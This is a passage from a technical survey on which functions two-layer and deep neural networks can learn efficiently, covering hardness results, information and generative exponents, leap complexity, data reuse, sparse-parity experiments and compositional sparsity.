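Finding the function is the hard part. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014), Francis Bach studies a greedy method that builds the network one neuron at a time. Fitting the data subject to $\|f\|_1\le Q$ is a convex problem in $\nu$, so local minima are no obstacle. At each step, the method computes the current errors $r_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ and looks for the neuron that correlates with them best:

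$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i)\Big|.$$

It then shrinks the existing network slightly and adds this neuron with output weight proportional to $Q$ or $-Q$. After $t$ steps, the network has $t$ neurons and its loss is within about $Q^2/t$ of the best in the class, so the method constructs a network that achieves Barron's rate.

No known algorithm finds the next neuron in polynomial time in general. Trying every possible set of active examples, as in the brute-force fit of a single neuron, would mean checking about $10^{139}$ cases for 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. The search need not be exact, because if every step finds a neuron with at least half the best correlation, the result still competes with all functions of norm at most $Q/2$.

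Even a much cruder approximation is probably out of reach. Suppose the labels come from a function $f^*$ of norm $Q$ with average zero. Since $f^*$ is itself a weighted total of neurons,

$$\mathbb{E}[f^{*2}]=\int\mathbb{E}[f^*(x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)]\,d\nu(w)\;\le\;Q\,\max_w\big|\mathbb{E}[f^*(x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)]\big|,$$

so some neuron has a correlation of at least $\mathrm{Var}(f^*)/Q$. An algorithm that found any neuron with a polynomial fraction of that correlation would be a weak learner. The two-layer networks of Li and colleagues have polynomial norm, and weak learning of those networks is hard on Gaussian inputs with slightly noisy labels if the lattice assumption holds. Under that assumption, the greedy step is hard even in a rough form.

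*Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models* (2021) proves a related hardness result without lattices. Finding the smallest norm $\|f\|_1$ among all functions that fit a data set exactly, to within an inverse polynomial in $n$, is NP-hard under a randomised reduction. Unlike the lattice argument, this result does not rule out a learner that predicts well with some other function.

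The class also contains every parity, because the network from the opening section that computes the parity of $d$ signs has a norm of at most about $8d^2$. Gradient descent with large batches therefore fails to learn the class, even though a few examples would identify the function.

### Very wide networks reach the global optimum

These hardness results seem to conflict with a well-known theorem about very wide two-layer networks. In 2018, Chizat and Bach, and separately Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, analysed networks whose output is the average of $m$ neurons, so the sum is scaled by $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. With this scaling the weights move a long way during training, so the network does not reduce to a kernel method. As $m$ grows, the network approaches the *mean-field limit*, where training can be described by the distribution of the neurons, which changes smoothly in time.

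Chizat and Bach's theorem, as E and colleagues state it, assumes that the initial neurons cover every direction. Under this assumption, training reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when the forces that move the neurons converge to a limit. If the forces converged but the loss was not minimal, adding weight in some direction would still reduce the loss. Coverage guarantees that there are neurons near that direction, and these would keep growing, which contradicts the assumption that the network had settled at a higher loss. Training an infinitely wide network therefore requires no search for Bach's next neuron, because the network already has one in the right place.

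A finite-width network would need an enormous number of random neurons to cover every direction in high dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction lies within 60 degrees of a given one with probability about $10^{-64}$. Neurons do not have to start near the target direction, since training can turn them, but this requires a gradient that points them toward it, and for a parity the gradient is exponentially small.

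The convergence theorem also lets the training time $T$ go to infinity without giving a rate, and it does not prove that the forces settle. Bartlett and colleagues state the mean-field limit for a fixed $T$ as the width goes to infinity, and in Mei, Montanari and Nguyen's bound, the width that guarantees a finite network stays close to the limit grows exponentially with $T$. The theorem is therefore consistent with the query lower bounds, which rule out a version with polynomial width and time for all bounded-norm targets, at least for gradient descent with large batches.

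Stephan Wojtowytsch and Weinan E proved that training can be extremely slow when the target is outside the bounded-norm class. In time $t$, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps can move the weights by at most about $\sqrt t$ times the square root of the drop in loss. The norm $\|f\|_1$ is quadratic in the weights, so it grows at most linearly with $t$, and they show that its growth is in fact slower than linear. When the dimension $d$ is high, some functions with slope at most 1 are far from every function of moderate norm. Even the closest function of norm $t$ can be at a distance of about $t^{-2/(d-2)}$, which gives a squared loss of about $t^{-4/(d-2)}$. For a suitable target, the loss therefore cannot keep falling as fast as $t^{-a}$ for any $a > 4/(d-2)$.

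At $d=102$ that power is 0.04, so reducing the loss tenfold takes $10^{25}$ times as long. The result holds for infinitely wide networks with inputs drawn uniformly from a cube, even with unlimited training data. E and colleagues describe experiments in which training speed seemed to depend on the dimension only for targets outside the class. The targets tested were simple, and parities show that the pattern cannot hold for the whole class.

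### The open question

Researchers have asked parts of this question for years. E and colleagues include "Does the training process converge to a good solution? How fast?" among the basic questions about training. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that networks are tractable because they have more weights than training examples, but write that "a satisfactory theory of this phenomenon is still lacking" outside the regime where the network is nearly linear. Their hypothesis concerns fitting the training data, which is a weaker requirement than predicting well on new data. Ganguli and Constantinescu saw training succeed on the parity and fail on the sawtooth, and they call the boundary between such targets "the natural next question".

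None of them states the open question as one about a class of functions. Doing so requires specifying the training method, because the answer depends on it. Assume a fixed activation, standard Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian initial weights, and stochastic gradient descent with a specified batch size and numerical precision. A sequence of targets $f_d$, one for each dimension $d$, is *learnable* if there is a polynomial $p$ such that a two-layer network with $p(d,1/\varepsilon)$ neurons, trained for $p(d,1/\varepsilon)$ steps, reaches a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. The open question is to find a property of the targets that holds exactly for the learnable sequences and can be checked without running the training.

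The random initial weights in this definition exclude the specially programmed networks of Abbe and Sandon, which can imitate any polynomial-time algorithm. They also make it meaningful to call a single function learnable, because training does equally well on $f$ and on any rotated copy of $f$, by the same kind of symmetry that Abbe and Sandon used for parities. The network therefore cannot succeed by having the answer built in.

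The set of functions that two-layer networks learn efficiently lies between the two classes. Training only the output weights of a wide random network is a convex problem, and it learns functions whose kernel norm is polynomial in $d$. A network of polynomial size whose weights stay polynomial computes a function whose bounded norm is polynomial, so every learnable target is a limit of such functions. Neither bound is tight. Gradient descent learns single neurons that no kernel learns efficiently, and in the large-batch setting it fails to learn parities even though they have polynomial bounded norm.

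A bound on the number of examples needed to learn a class of functions does not show that learning them is computationally feasible. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) prove such a bound for deep networks of limited norm learning functions built from pieces with few inputs each. They point out that every efficiently computable function has this form. That includes the decryption functions of secure ciphers, which are computationally infeasible to learn.

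A third norm between the two would not exactly describe what training can learn either. The sum $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots$, up to the product of $k$ signs, is an example. Training can learn this sum quickly because each term helps it find the next coordinate, and the same is true without the last term. The difference between the two sums is the parity of $k$ coordinates, which is hard to learn when $k$ is large. But the norm of a difference is at most the sum of the norms, so any norm that is small for both sums is also small for the parity. Whether training finds a target depends on which parts of it can be detected before the others, and a norm does not measure that.

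## How fast do networks learn functions of a few directions or coordinates?

Researchers best understand the order in which training detects the parts of a target when the target depends on the input only through a few unknown directions or, for $\pm1$ inputs, a few unknown coordinates. They can often predict how the number of examples needed to learn such a target grows with the input dimension $d$. The simplest case is $y=g(w\cdot x)$, where $x$ is standard Gaussian, $w$ is an unknown vector of length 1, and $g$ is a fixed function of one variable, called the link. About $d$ examples determine $w$, since it has $d$ entries, but training may need far more.

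### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analysed a single neuron $g(v\cdot x)$ whose weight vector $v$ also has length 1. Let $m=v\cdot w$ be the overlap between the two directions, and let $u_j$ be the coefficient of $g$ on the Hermite polynomial $h_j$. By the rule for Hermite polynomials along two directions, the expected squared loss on exact labels is

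$$2\sum_{j\ge1}u_j^2\,(1-m^j).$$

The *information exponent* $k$ is the lowest degree $j\ge1$ for which $u_j$ is not zero. It is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for $z^2$ and $|z|$, and 3 for $z^3-3z$, although $z^3$ alone has exponent 1.

When the overlap $m$ is small, the loss depends on it mainly through $m^k$, so the slope that pulls $v$ towards $w$ is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. A random $v$ has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.03 for $d=1000$. The factor $m^{k-1}$ is then 1 for $k=1$, 0.03 for $k=2$ and 0.001 for $k=3$. The gradient on a single example has length about $\sqrt d$ and points in an almost random direction, so SGD must take small steps to keep this noise from overwhelming the signal.

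Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) calculate the resulting speed in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*. With the best step size, each new example raises the overlap $m$ by about $m^{2k-3}/d$. For $k=3$ and $m=1/\sqrt d$, the gain is $d^{-5/2}$, so it takes about $d^2$ examples to double the overlap. Later doublings take fewer examples. For $k=2$, the overlap grows by a factor of $1+1/d$ per example, so it takes about $d\log d$ examples to reach a constant.

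Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates for online SGD, which uses each example once. From a random start with positive overlap, SGD finds $w$ with about $d$ examples if $k=1$, about $d\log d$ if $k=2$ and about $d^{k-1}$ if $k\ge3$, up to further logarithmic factors. With fewer examples, the overlap stays close to zero for the step sizes they consider.

Almost all the examples go into the search for a first noticeable overlap. One experiment with $d=3000$ and the link $z^3-3z$ used 90 million examples, ten times $d^2$, and the search took up most of the run. A run of 1.5 million examples was more than enough when training started at an overlap of 0.5.

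These results assume that the neuron's activation matches the link. If the two have different Hermite coefficients, SGD can stop before the neuron fully aligns with $w$. In an example from Ben Arous and colleagues, the degree-2 terms attract the neuron towards $w$ and equally strong degree-4 terms repel it, so the overlap settles at $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. A wide network can avoid this, because its neurons have different offsets and its output layer can combine them to fit an unknown link.

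### Closing the gap to correlational queries

The correlational lower bound is below the $d^{k-1}$ examples that online SGD needs. Damian and colleagues showed in 2023 that a learner making polynomially many correlational queries needs a tolerance of about $d^{-k/4}$, ignoring logarithms, because targets along random directions are nearly uncorrelated. This tolerance corresponds to $d^{k/2}$ examples. For $d=1000$ and $k=3$, that is about 32,000 examples, whereas online SGD needs about a million.

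They also reached this bound with a modified form of online SGD. At each step, they replaced the loss at $v$ with its average over unit vectors formed by adding a random perpendicular vector of length $\lambda$ to $v$ and rescaling. This averaging weakens the noise much more than the signal. For $k=4$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=10$, the signal shrinks about a hundredfold and the noise about ten-thousandfold, and the number of examples needed falls from about $10^{12}$ to about $10^8$. The largest useful value is $\lambda=d^{1/4}$, which gives $d^{k/2}$ examples. Earlier work had found that the randomness of small batches has a similar smoothing effect, but the theorem requires explicit averaging.

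### Transforming the label

A learner can do better still if it changes the labels before it correlates them with the input. Take $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=w\cdot x$. The labels have no linear correlation with the input, because

$$\mathbb{E}[yz]=\mathbb{E}[z^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]=3-3=0.$$

If the learner cubes the labels first, the correlation is

$$\mathbb{E}[y^3z]=\mathbb{E}[z^{10}-9z^8+27z^6-27z^4]=945-945+405-81=324.$$

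The average of $y^3x$ is therefore $324\,w$, which reveals the direction.

This works because large labels identify inputs with large $z$. A label exceeds 2 only if $z$ does, which happens for 2.3% of inputs. With $d=1000$, a learner could draw about 44,000 examples, keep the roughly 1,000 with $y>2$, and average those inputs to get a vector whose overlap with $w$ is about 0.92. In the plain correlation, the contribution of these examples cancels against that of the small labels. Cubing prevents this by giving the large labels more weight.

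The *generative exponent* $k^*$ is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues introduced it in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024). They proved that SQ learners with polynomially many queries need answers about as accurate as averages over $d^{k^*/2}$ examples, and that low-degree polynomials fail to detect the hidden direction with fewer examples than that. A polynomial-time algorithm that transforms the labels, averages Hermite tensors and refines the result matches this bound, and needs about $d$ examples when $k^*$ is 1 or 2. The low-degree result is only evidence about other kinds of algorithm, and Mao's counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture weaken that evidence.

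For every polynomial link, $k^*$ is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if the polynomial is even. An even link gives the same labels for $w$ and $-w$, so no transformation can create a linear correlation. Some non-polynomial links have higher exponents. For $g(z)=z^2e^{-z^2}$, a label of 0.3 means that $z^2$ is 0.49 with probability 0.6 or 1.78 with probability 0.4, so its average is 1, the same as without the label. This is true for every label, so no transformation exposes a quadratic correlation, and $k^*=4$. Damian and colleagues constructed smooth links with every value of $k^*$.

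The table gives the number of examples up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Link $g(z)$ | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Online SGD | Best correlational learner | Best SQ learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| $z^2$ | 2 | 2 | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1 | $d^2$ | $d^{3/2}$ | $d$ |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | 2 | $d^3$ | $d^2$ | $d$ |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 4 | $d^3$ | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |

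### Why a second look at the same data helps

In practice, people train on the same examples many times, and this lets SGD on the squared loss transform the labels without any change to the loss. Suppose a neuron $\sigma(v\cdot x)$ starts at $v=0$, and keep only the part of the gradient that contains the label. One step of size $\eta$ on an example $(x,y)$ moves $v$ to $\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$. A second step on the same example then adds

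$$\eta\,y\,\sigma'\big(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2\,y\big)\,x.$$

Since $\|x\|^2$ is about $d$, a step size of order $1/d$ turns the argument of $\sigma'$ into $cy$ for some constant $c$. The second step therefore uses $y\,\sigma'(cy)$ instead of $y$. Expanding $\sigma'$ gives terms in $y, y^2, y^3, \ldots$ For the link $z^3-3z$, the $y$ and $y^2$ terms average to zero when multiplied by $x$, but the average for the $y^3$ term points along $w$. If the second step used a fresh example $x'$, the argument would contain $x\cdot x'$ instead of $\|x\|^2$. Since $x\cdot x'$ is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, the label would stay almost unchanged.

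The correlational lower bound does not apply here, because after one step the weights depend on the same examples that the next step uses.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two gradient steps on the same batch of order $d$ examples are enough to align a network with every direction that correlates linearly with some polynomial transformation of the label. The proof requires a smooth activation, but they also tested a ReLU neuron with $d=5000$ and 15,000 examples. For the target $z^3-3z$, the neuron clearly overlapped with the target direction after two steps, while gradient descent on fresh batches made no progress. For the even target $z^4-6z^2+3$, neither method made progress in a fixed number of steps.

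Links that are even functions take only slightly longer. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, process one example at a time but compute two gradients on each, as some existing optimisers, such as extragradient methods, do. For every polynomial link, their procedure reaches a constant overlap after about $d\log^2d$ examples.

Overlap with the hidden direction does not by itself guarantee a good prediction. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network trained on reused batches reaches vanishing test error for every polynomial link, with $d$ examples up to logarithmic factors. Their procedure trains the first layer before the second and gives the neurons specially chosen polynomial activations. In their experiment, an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024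 neurons learned $z^3-3z$ from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$ when it took up to 16,384 steps on the same data. With fresh data at every step, the network did not find the direction after on the order of $d^2$ examples. For links with $k^*>2$, their proof requires $d^{k^*-1}$ examples, more than the $d^{k^*/2}$ that suffice for the best SQ learner.

### Staircases and leaps

To see how much a detectable first coordinate saves, take uniform $\pm1$ inputs with $d=1000$ and compare the targets

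$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3,$$

where the learner does not know which three coordinates matter.

If the target is the product alone and the weights of a neuron $\sigma(v\cdot x)$ all have size about $1/\sqrt d$, the gradient signal for the first weight is $\mathbb{E}[x_2x_3\,\sigma'(v\cdot x)]$. This is roughly proportional to $v_2v_3$, so it is about $1/d=0.001$. The gradient on one example fluctuates by about 1, so SGD needs about a million examples to detect the signal.

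In the sum, the term $x_1$ gives the first weight a signal of constant size, and about $d$ examples are enough for that weight to grow. The term $x_1x_2$ then gives the second weight the signal $\mathbb{E}[x_1\,\sigma'(v\cdot x)]$, which is tiny while $v_1$ is small but has constant size once $v_1$ is large. The third weight grows in the same way after the second. SGD learns the whole sum in about a thousand steps, up to a constant factor, compared with about a million for the product alone.

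Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference by the *leap*. Write the target as a sum of products of coordinates and list the terms in some order. Each term may contain coordinates that no earlier term contained. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates in any one term, for the order that makes this number as small as possible. A target with leap 1 has the *staircase property*. The sum above has leap 1, the product alone has leap 3, and

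$$x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$$

has leap 4. For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new coordinate counts with its degree. The leap of $h_k(x_1)$ is therefore $k$, the same as its information exponent.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjecture that a fully connected network trained by online SGD on the squared loss learns a target with leap $L$ in about $d^{\max(L-1,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture assumes that the initial weights favour no direction and that the number of relevant coordinates is fixed, and it excludes certain exceptional choices of the target's coefficients. They proved it for two-layer networks with smooth activations and some targets on Gaussian data, training the layers separately and projecting the weights after each step.

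Ordinary training showed the same pattern in an experiment with $d=100$ and 300 neurons. The target was the sum of the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant coordinates. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned another product. The training time for each product matched the predicted powers $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$. A kernel method would need about $d^{14}=10^{28}$ examples.

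An extra term can therefore make a target much easier to learn. Learning a product of four unknown coordinates out of $d = 1{,}000$ takes about $d^3$, or a billion, steps. If the target also contains the product of two of those four, its leap falls from 4 to 2, and learning it takes on the order of a thousand steps, up to logarithmic factors.

Abbe and colleagues expected that reusing data would lower the number of examples only to about $d^{L/2}$. Dandi and colleagues disproved this for Gaussian inputs by showing that two steps on the same batch need only about $d$ examples for many targets, whatever their leap. Reuse cannot help in this way when the target is a product of $\pm1$ coordinates, because transforming two-valued labels adds no information. Consistent with this, Arnaboldi and colleagues found that sparse parities are among the targets that stay hard for their method.

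### Changing the loss

Changing the loss can also transform the labels, even if training uses each example only once. The gradient on an example depends on the label $y$ through the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's current prediction $u$. For the squared loss, this derivative is proportional to $u-y$, which is linear in the label. For the absolute loss $|u-y|$, it is $+1$ if the prediction is above the label and $-1$ if it is below, so each value of $u$ sets a different threshold on the label.

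Consider the target

$$y=8x_1x_2x_3+4x_2x_3x_4+2x_1x_2x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

Under the squared loss, the function has leap 3, because no single coordinate or product of two coordinates correlates with $y$. But $y=15$ only if all four products equal 1, which requires all four coordinates to equal 1. Thresholding $y$ at 14 therefore gives a label that correlates with every relevant coordinate, which lowers the leap from 3 to 1.

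Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, defined a leap for each loss in this way and proved that it determines how many queries a gradient-based learner needs. The squared loss has the same power as correlational queries, and the absolute loss has the same power as general statistical queries. With $P$ relevant coordinates, the leap can be $P-1$ for the squared loss but 1 for the absolute loss, though the two are always equal for $\pm1$ labels. They also showed that, for uniform $\pm1$ inputs, online SGD on a two-layer network learns a target in order $d$ steps if its leap for the chosen loss is 1, and that training stalls on that timescale if the leap is larger.

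### Experiments on sparse parities

Sparse parities are a natural test for ordinary training because they have the largest leap possible for their number of coordinates, and reusing data or changing the loss does not transform their labels. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the parity of $k=2$, 3 or 4 unknown coordinates out of $d=10$, 20 or 30. They tried 15 kinds of network, including two-layer ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons and single neurons with wave-like activations, and varied the loss, the distribution of the initial weights and the batch size (1 to 1,024). They counted a combination as successful if, at one or more of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs.

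Every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew as a power of $d$, with an exponent proportional to $k$, as the SQ lower bounds for sparse parities would suggest. Small transformers also learned the parities, but only with batches of at least 16 examples, as did two-layer networks with $k$ neurons.

In most runs the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues found several signs that SGD was not searching at random for the right subset, although a random search would produce the same pattern. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. How long a run took also depended mostly on its initial weights and little on the examples it drew.

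During the flat period, the weights on the relevant coordinates grow. The loss barely changes until all $k$ weights are large, because a product of $k$ signs is uncorrelated with any function of fewer than $k$ of those signs. At the start, the average gradient is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ on a relevant coordinate and $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ on any other. For $d=50$ and $k=3$, these are 0.02 and 0.0004. Barak and colleagues used this gap to prove that two-layer networks with about $2^{O(k)}$ neurons and batches of $d^{O(k)}$ examples learn the parity in a number of steps that does not grow with $d$.

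These experiments were small. With $d=30$ and $k=4$, a computer can check all 27,405 subsets in moments. The measured power of $d$ was higher on larger problems, so the power measured on small ones may be too low.

### When the number of directions grows

All these results assume that the number of relevant directions stays fixed as $d$ grows. If it grows too, transforming the labels can stop working. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) considers sums of $d^\gamma$ terms, each a polynomial of its own direction. Each polynomial has a generative exponent of at most 2, so about $d$ examples would suffice to learn it alone. But for any fixed $\gamma>0$, the paper shows that the power of $d$ that SQ learners need to learn the sum can be arbitrarily large, depending on the degrees of the polynomials. The label nearly determines $z$ when there is a single direction, but in a sum of a thousand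 equally large terms, each term accounts for only a thousandth of the label's variance, so a transformation of the label can hardly single it out.

The terms need not be equally large. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a target that combines $d^\varepsilon$ hidden features, each a random polynomial of degree $q$ in the input, where the $i$-th feature has a weight $a_i$ proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$. An algorithm that computes the leading eigenvectors of a label-weighted matrix finds the $i$-th feature once it has about $d^q/a_i^2$ examples. For $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the hundredth feature needs a hundred times as many examples as the first. The algorithm finds each feature abruptly, but the test error, which is roughly the sum of $a_i^2$ over the features not yet found, falls smoothly as a power of the number of examples.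 The proof covers a spectral algorithm that works layer by layer, not SGD, though *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a simplified limit of gradient-based training.

According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), heavy label noise can also create a large gap between the number of examples that suffice to determine the target and the number that efficient algorithms need, even for targets that look easy judging by their generative exponent. For sums of neurons, the same mechanism delays when a learner can tell the individual neurons apart.

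### Exponents and the boundary of the learnable class

For a fixed link and a fixed number of coordinates, every step or sample count in this section is a power of $d$. The exponents therefore rank targets by how fast SGD learns them, and they separate learnable from unlearnable targets only when the target changes with $d$. For example, the parity of $\log_2 d$ coordinates has a leap of $\log_2 d$, so the predicted number of steps grows faster than any polynomial in $d$ and is already about $10^{27}$ for $d=1000$.

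An exponent can also be misleading when the link changes with $d$, because it depends on which Hermite coefficients are zero but not on how small the others are. The cosine target $\cos(2\pi\gamma\,w\cdot x)$, on which Shamir showed that gradient descent stalls, has an information exponent of only 2. But its coefficient on $h_2$ is about $-7\times10^{-8}$ for $\gamma=1$ and shrinks roughly like $e^{-2\pi^2\gamma^2}$ as $\gamma$ grows, so it is exponentially small in $d$ once $\gamma$ is of order $\sqrt d$.

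The exponents also depend on the input distribution, which the theory assumes is Gaussian or uniform with independent coordinates. Suppose each independent $\pm1$ coordinate has average $\tfrac12$ instead of 0. The covariance of $x_1x_2x_3$ with $x_1$ is then $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac3{16}$, so a network can start learning this parity from a single coordinate, although the parity has leap 3 on uniform inputs. Barak and colleagues list several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently on suitable non-uniform inputs. For real training data such as photographs or text, nobody can compute these exponents, because nobody can write down the input distribution or expand the target in a basis that fits it.

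## Does depth enlarge the class of learnable functions?

Most networks used in practice have many layers, but the learnability results so far mainly concern networks with one hidden layer. Extra layers enlarge the class of functions that a network of moderate size can express. Depending on the data, they may also enlarge the class that training can find. In the cases where researchers have proved that they do, the data reveal the steps of the target's computation one at a time.

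### What extra layers can express

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, use a function of $2m^3$ bits that deep networks express far more cheaply than two-layer ones:

$$f(x,y)=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{m}\ \bigvee_{j=1}^{m^2}\,(x_{ij}\wedge y_{ij}).$$

The function equals 1 if, for every $i$, some $j$ has $x_{ij}=y_{ij}=1$. A tree of $2m^3-1$ two-input gates computes it, so a deep network with a few neurons per gate can compute it too.

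Now write the values of $f$ as a matrix, with a row for each $x$ and a column for each $y$. A ReLU neuron whose weights are whole numbers of polynomial size depends on $x$ only through one weighted sum, which takes polynomially many values. The matrix of its outputs therefore has polynomial rank, and so does the matrix of a small two-layer network. But Razborov and Sherstov proved that any matrix with the same pattern of signs as $f$ has rank at least $2^{cm}$ for some constant $c>0$. A two-layer network with bounded weights therefore needs exponentially many neurons in $m$ to get every input right by a fixed margin. (A smaller one might still be right on most inputs.)

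Expressive power alone does not make a function learnable. Deep networks can exactly represent the sawtooth function formed by repeatedly composing the tent map with itself, but Ganguli and Constantinescu could not train them on it beyond a few levels of composition.

### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and his co-workers have proposed compositional sparsity as an explanation of what depth contributes. A function of $d$ variables is *compositionally sparse* if it can be built from polynomially many pieces, each of which depends on at most $c$ variables for some small constant $c$. Parity qualifies, because a tree of two-input products computes it. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that deep networks succeed because they exploit this structure.

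The argument for depth is strongest for approximation. Suppose the target function has $d$ inputs and is composed of pieces that each take two inputs and have bounded slope. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound on the number of parameters a two-layer network needs grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, while a deep network wired like the target needs about $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$. For $d=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are $10^{20}$ and 2,000.

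Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. They translate the computation into a circuit with polynomially many logic gates, which are the pieces of the composition. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) proves a version for functions computed to any fixed precision and also gives a neural network that reaches the same precision.

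Every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity cannot separate learnable functions from unlearnable ones. Pseudorandom functions are the standard example of functions that are compositionally sparse but cannot be learned efficiently. One can be built from a generator that stretches a random string of 100 bits into 200 bits that no efficient test can tell from random. The function starts with a secret 100-bit string. For each bit of the input, it applies the generator to the current string and keeps the left half if the bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. After the last input bit, it outputs the first bit of the string. Every step consists of simple gates, but Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved in the 1980s that no efficient observer can tell the outputs from coin flips. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy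 to compute but hard to invert. Danhofer and colleagues call compositional sparsity necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning, and they list "Which Functions Are Learnable?" among their open questions.

The structure does lower the number of examples needed to determine the target. For a function of 1,024 variables with bounded slope and no other structure, the best possible squared error falls like $n^{-1/513}$ with $n$ examples. If the function is a binary tree of two-variable pieces, the bound of Huang and colleagues falls like $n^{-1/62}$, so reducing the bound tenfold still takes $10^{62}$ times as many examples. Earlier analyses give about $n^{-1/2}$, so a tenfold reduction takes only a hundred times as many, but they require networks with fewer parameters than examples. These rates describe the number of examples needed, not the computing time.

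### Every gate must correlate with the label

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz looked for a stronger condition in circuits shaped like a binary tree. The input has $d=2^L$ bits, and each gate computes an arbitrary function of two bits. The learner knows the wiring but not the gates. Its network has the same tree shape, with a small ReLU network in place of each gate. Gradient descent trains one level at a time, starting with the level nearest the input, and adjusts each level so that the average of its outputs predicts the label.

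When the target is ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_3$ OR $x_4$) on uniformly random bits, the label is 1 with probability $\tfrac34$ if at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, and always 0 if both are 0. Training therefore raises the output of the trainable gate with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ on three of the four input patterns and lowers it on the fourth, so the gate becomes an OR. When the target is the parity of all four bits, the label is 1 half the time for each pattern of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Training then moves the gate's output the same way on all four patterns, and the gate becomes a constant.

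The condition, *local correlation*, requires every gate that affects the result to correlate with the label more strongly than a constant does, by a margin $\Delta$. If the input bits are independent and each takes each of its two values with probability at least $\Delta$, layerwise training on about $\Delta^{-6}\log d$ examples produces, with high probability, a network that makes no errors. The running time is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\Delta$.

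Parities violate the condition on uniform bits but satisfy it when the bits are slightly biased. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a two-layer ReLU network with 128 neurons on the parity of five bits out of 128. Training failed on uniform bits but reached perfect accuracy when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6. With this bias, each of the five bits has a correlation of $0.2^4=0.0016$ with the label. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also prove that layerwise training learns parities of $\log_2 d$ bits in polynomial time if the bits are independent and each bit's probability of being 1 is at least a fixed distance from 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1.

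The condition also holds for every tree of AND and OR gates under an input distribution tailored to that tree. One generates an example by drawing the label at random and working down the tree, choosing for each gate a random pair of inputs that gives the required output. Every gate then has a correlation of at least $(2/3)^L=d^{-0.58}$ with the label, so layerwise training recovers the circuit in polynomial time. The function $f$ above is such a tree, so a deep network can learn it efficiently on this distribution, although no two-layer network of polynomial size with bounded weights computes it with a fixed margin. Depth enlarges the learnable class here, but only for a network whose connections already match the circuit and for inputs tailored to that circuit.

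### When the second level is simple only after the first

The theory of neural low-degree filtering, by Dandi and colleagues, does not need known wiring. They study networks whose layers train one after another from very small initial weights. Let $z$ be the output of the layers that have finished training. In this limit, each step changes a neuron's weight vector $w$ by a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[yz]$ plus a multiple of $Cw$, where

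$$C=\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,zz^\top].$$

Repeated multiplication by $C$ turns $w$ towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which correspond to the features whose squares correlate most strongly with the label. A feature becomes learnable when its correlation exceeds the sampling noise, and the next layer then searches for correlations among the features found so far.

The hierarchical target of Wortsman Zurich and colleagues, with equally strong features, makes this concrete. Take $d=100$ Gaussian inputs and ten hidden features $h_1,\dots,h_{10}$, each a random quadratic polynomial of the input. The second level combines their squares with random signs, and the label is a fixed function of the result:

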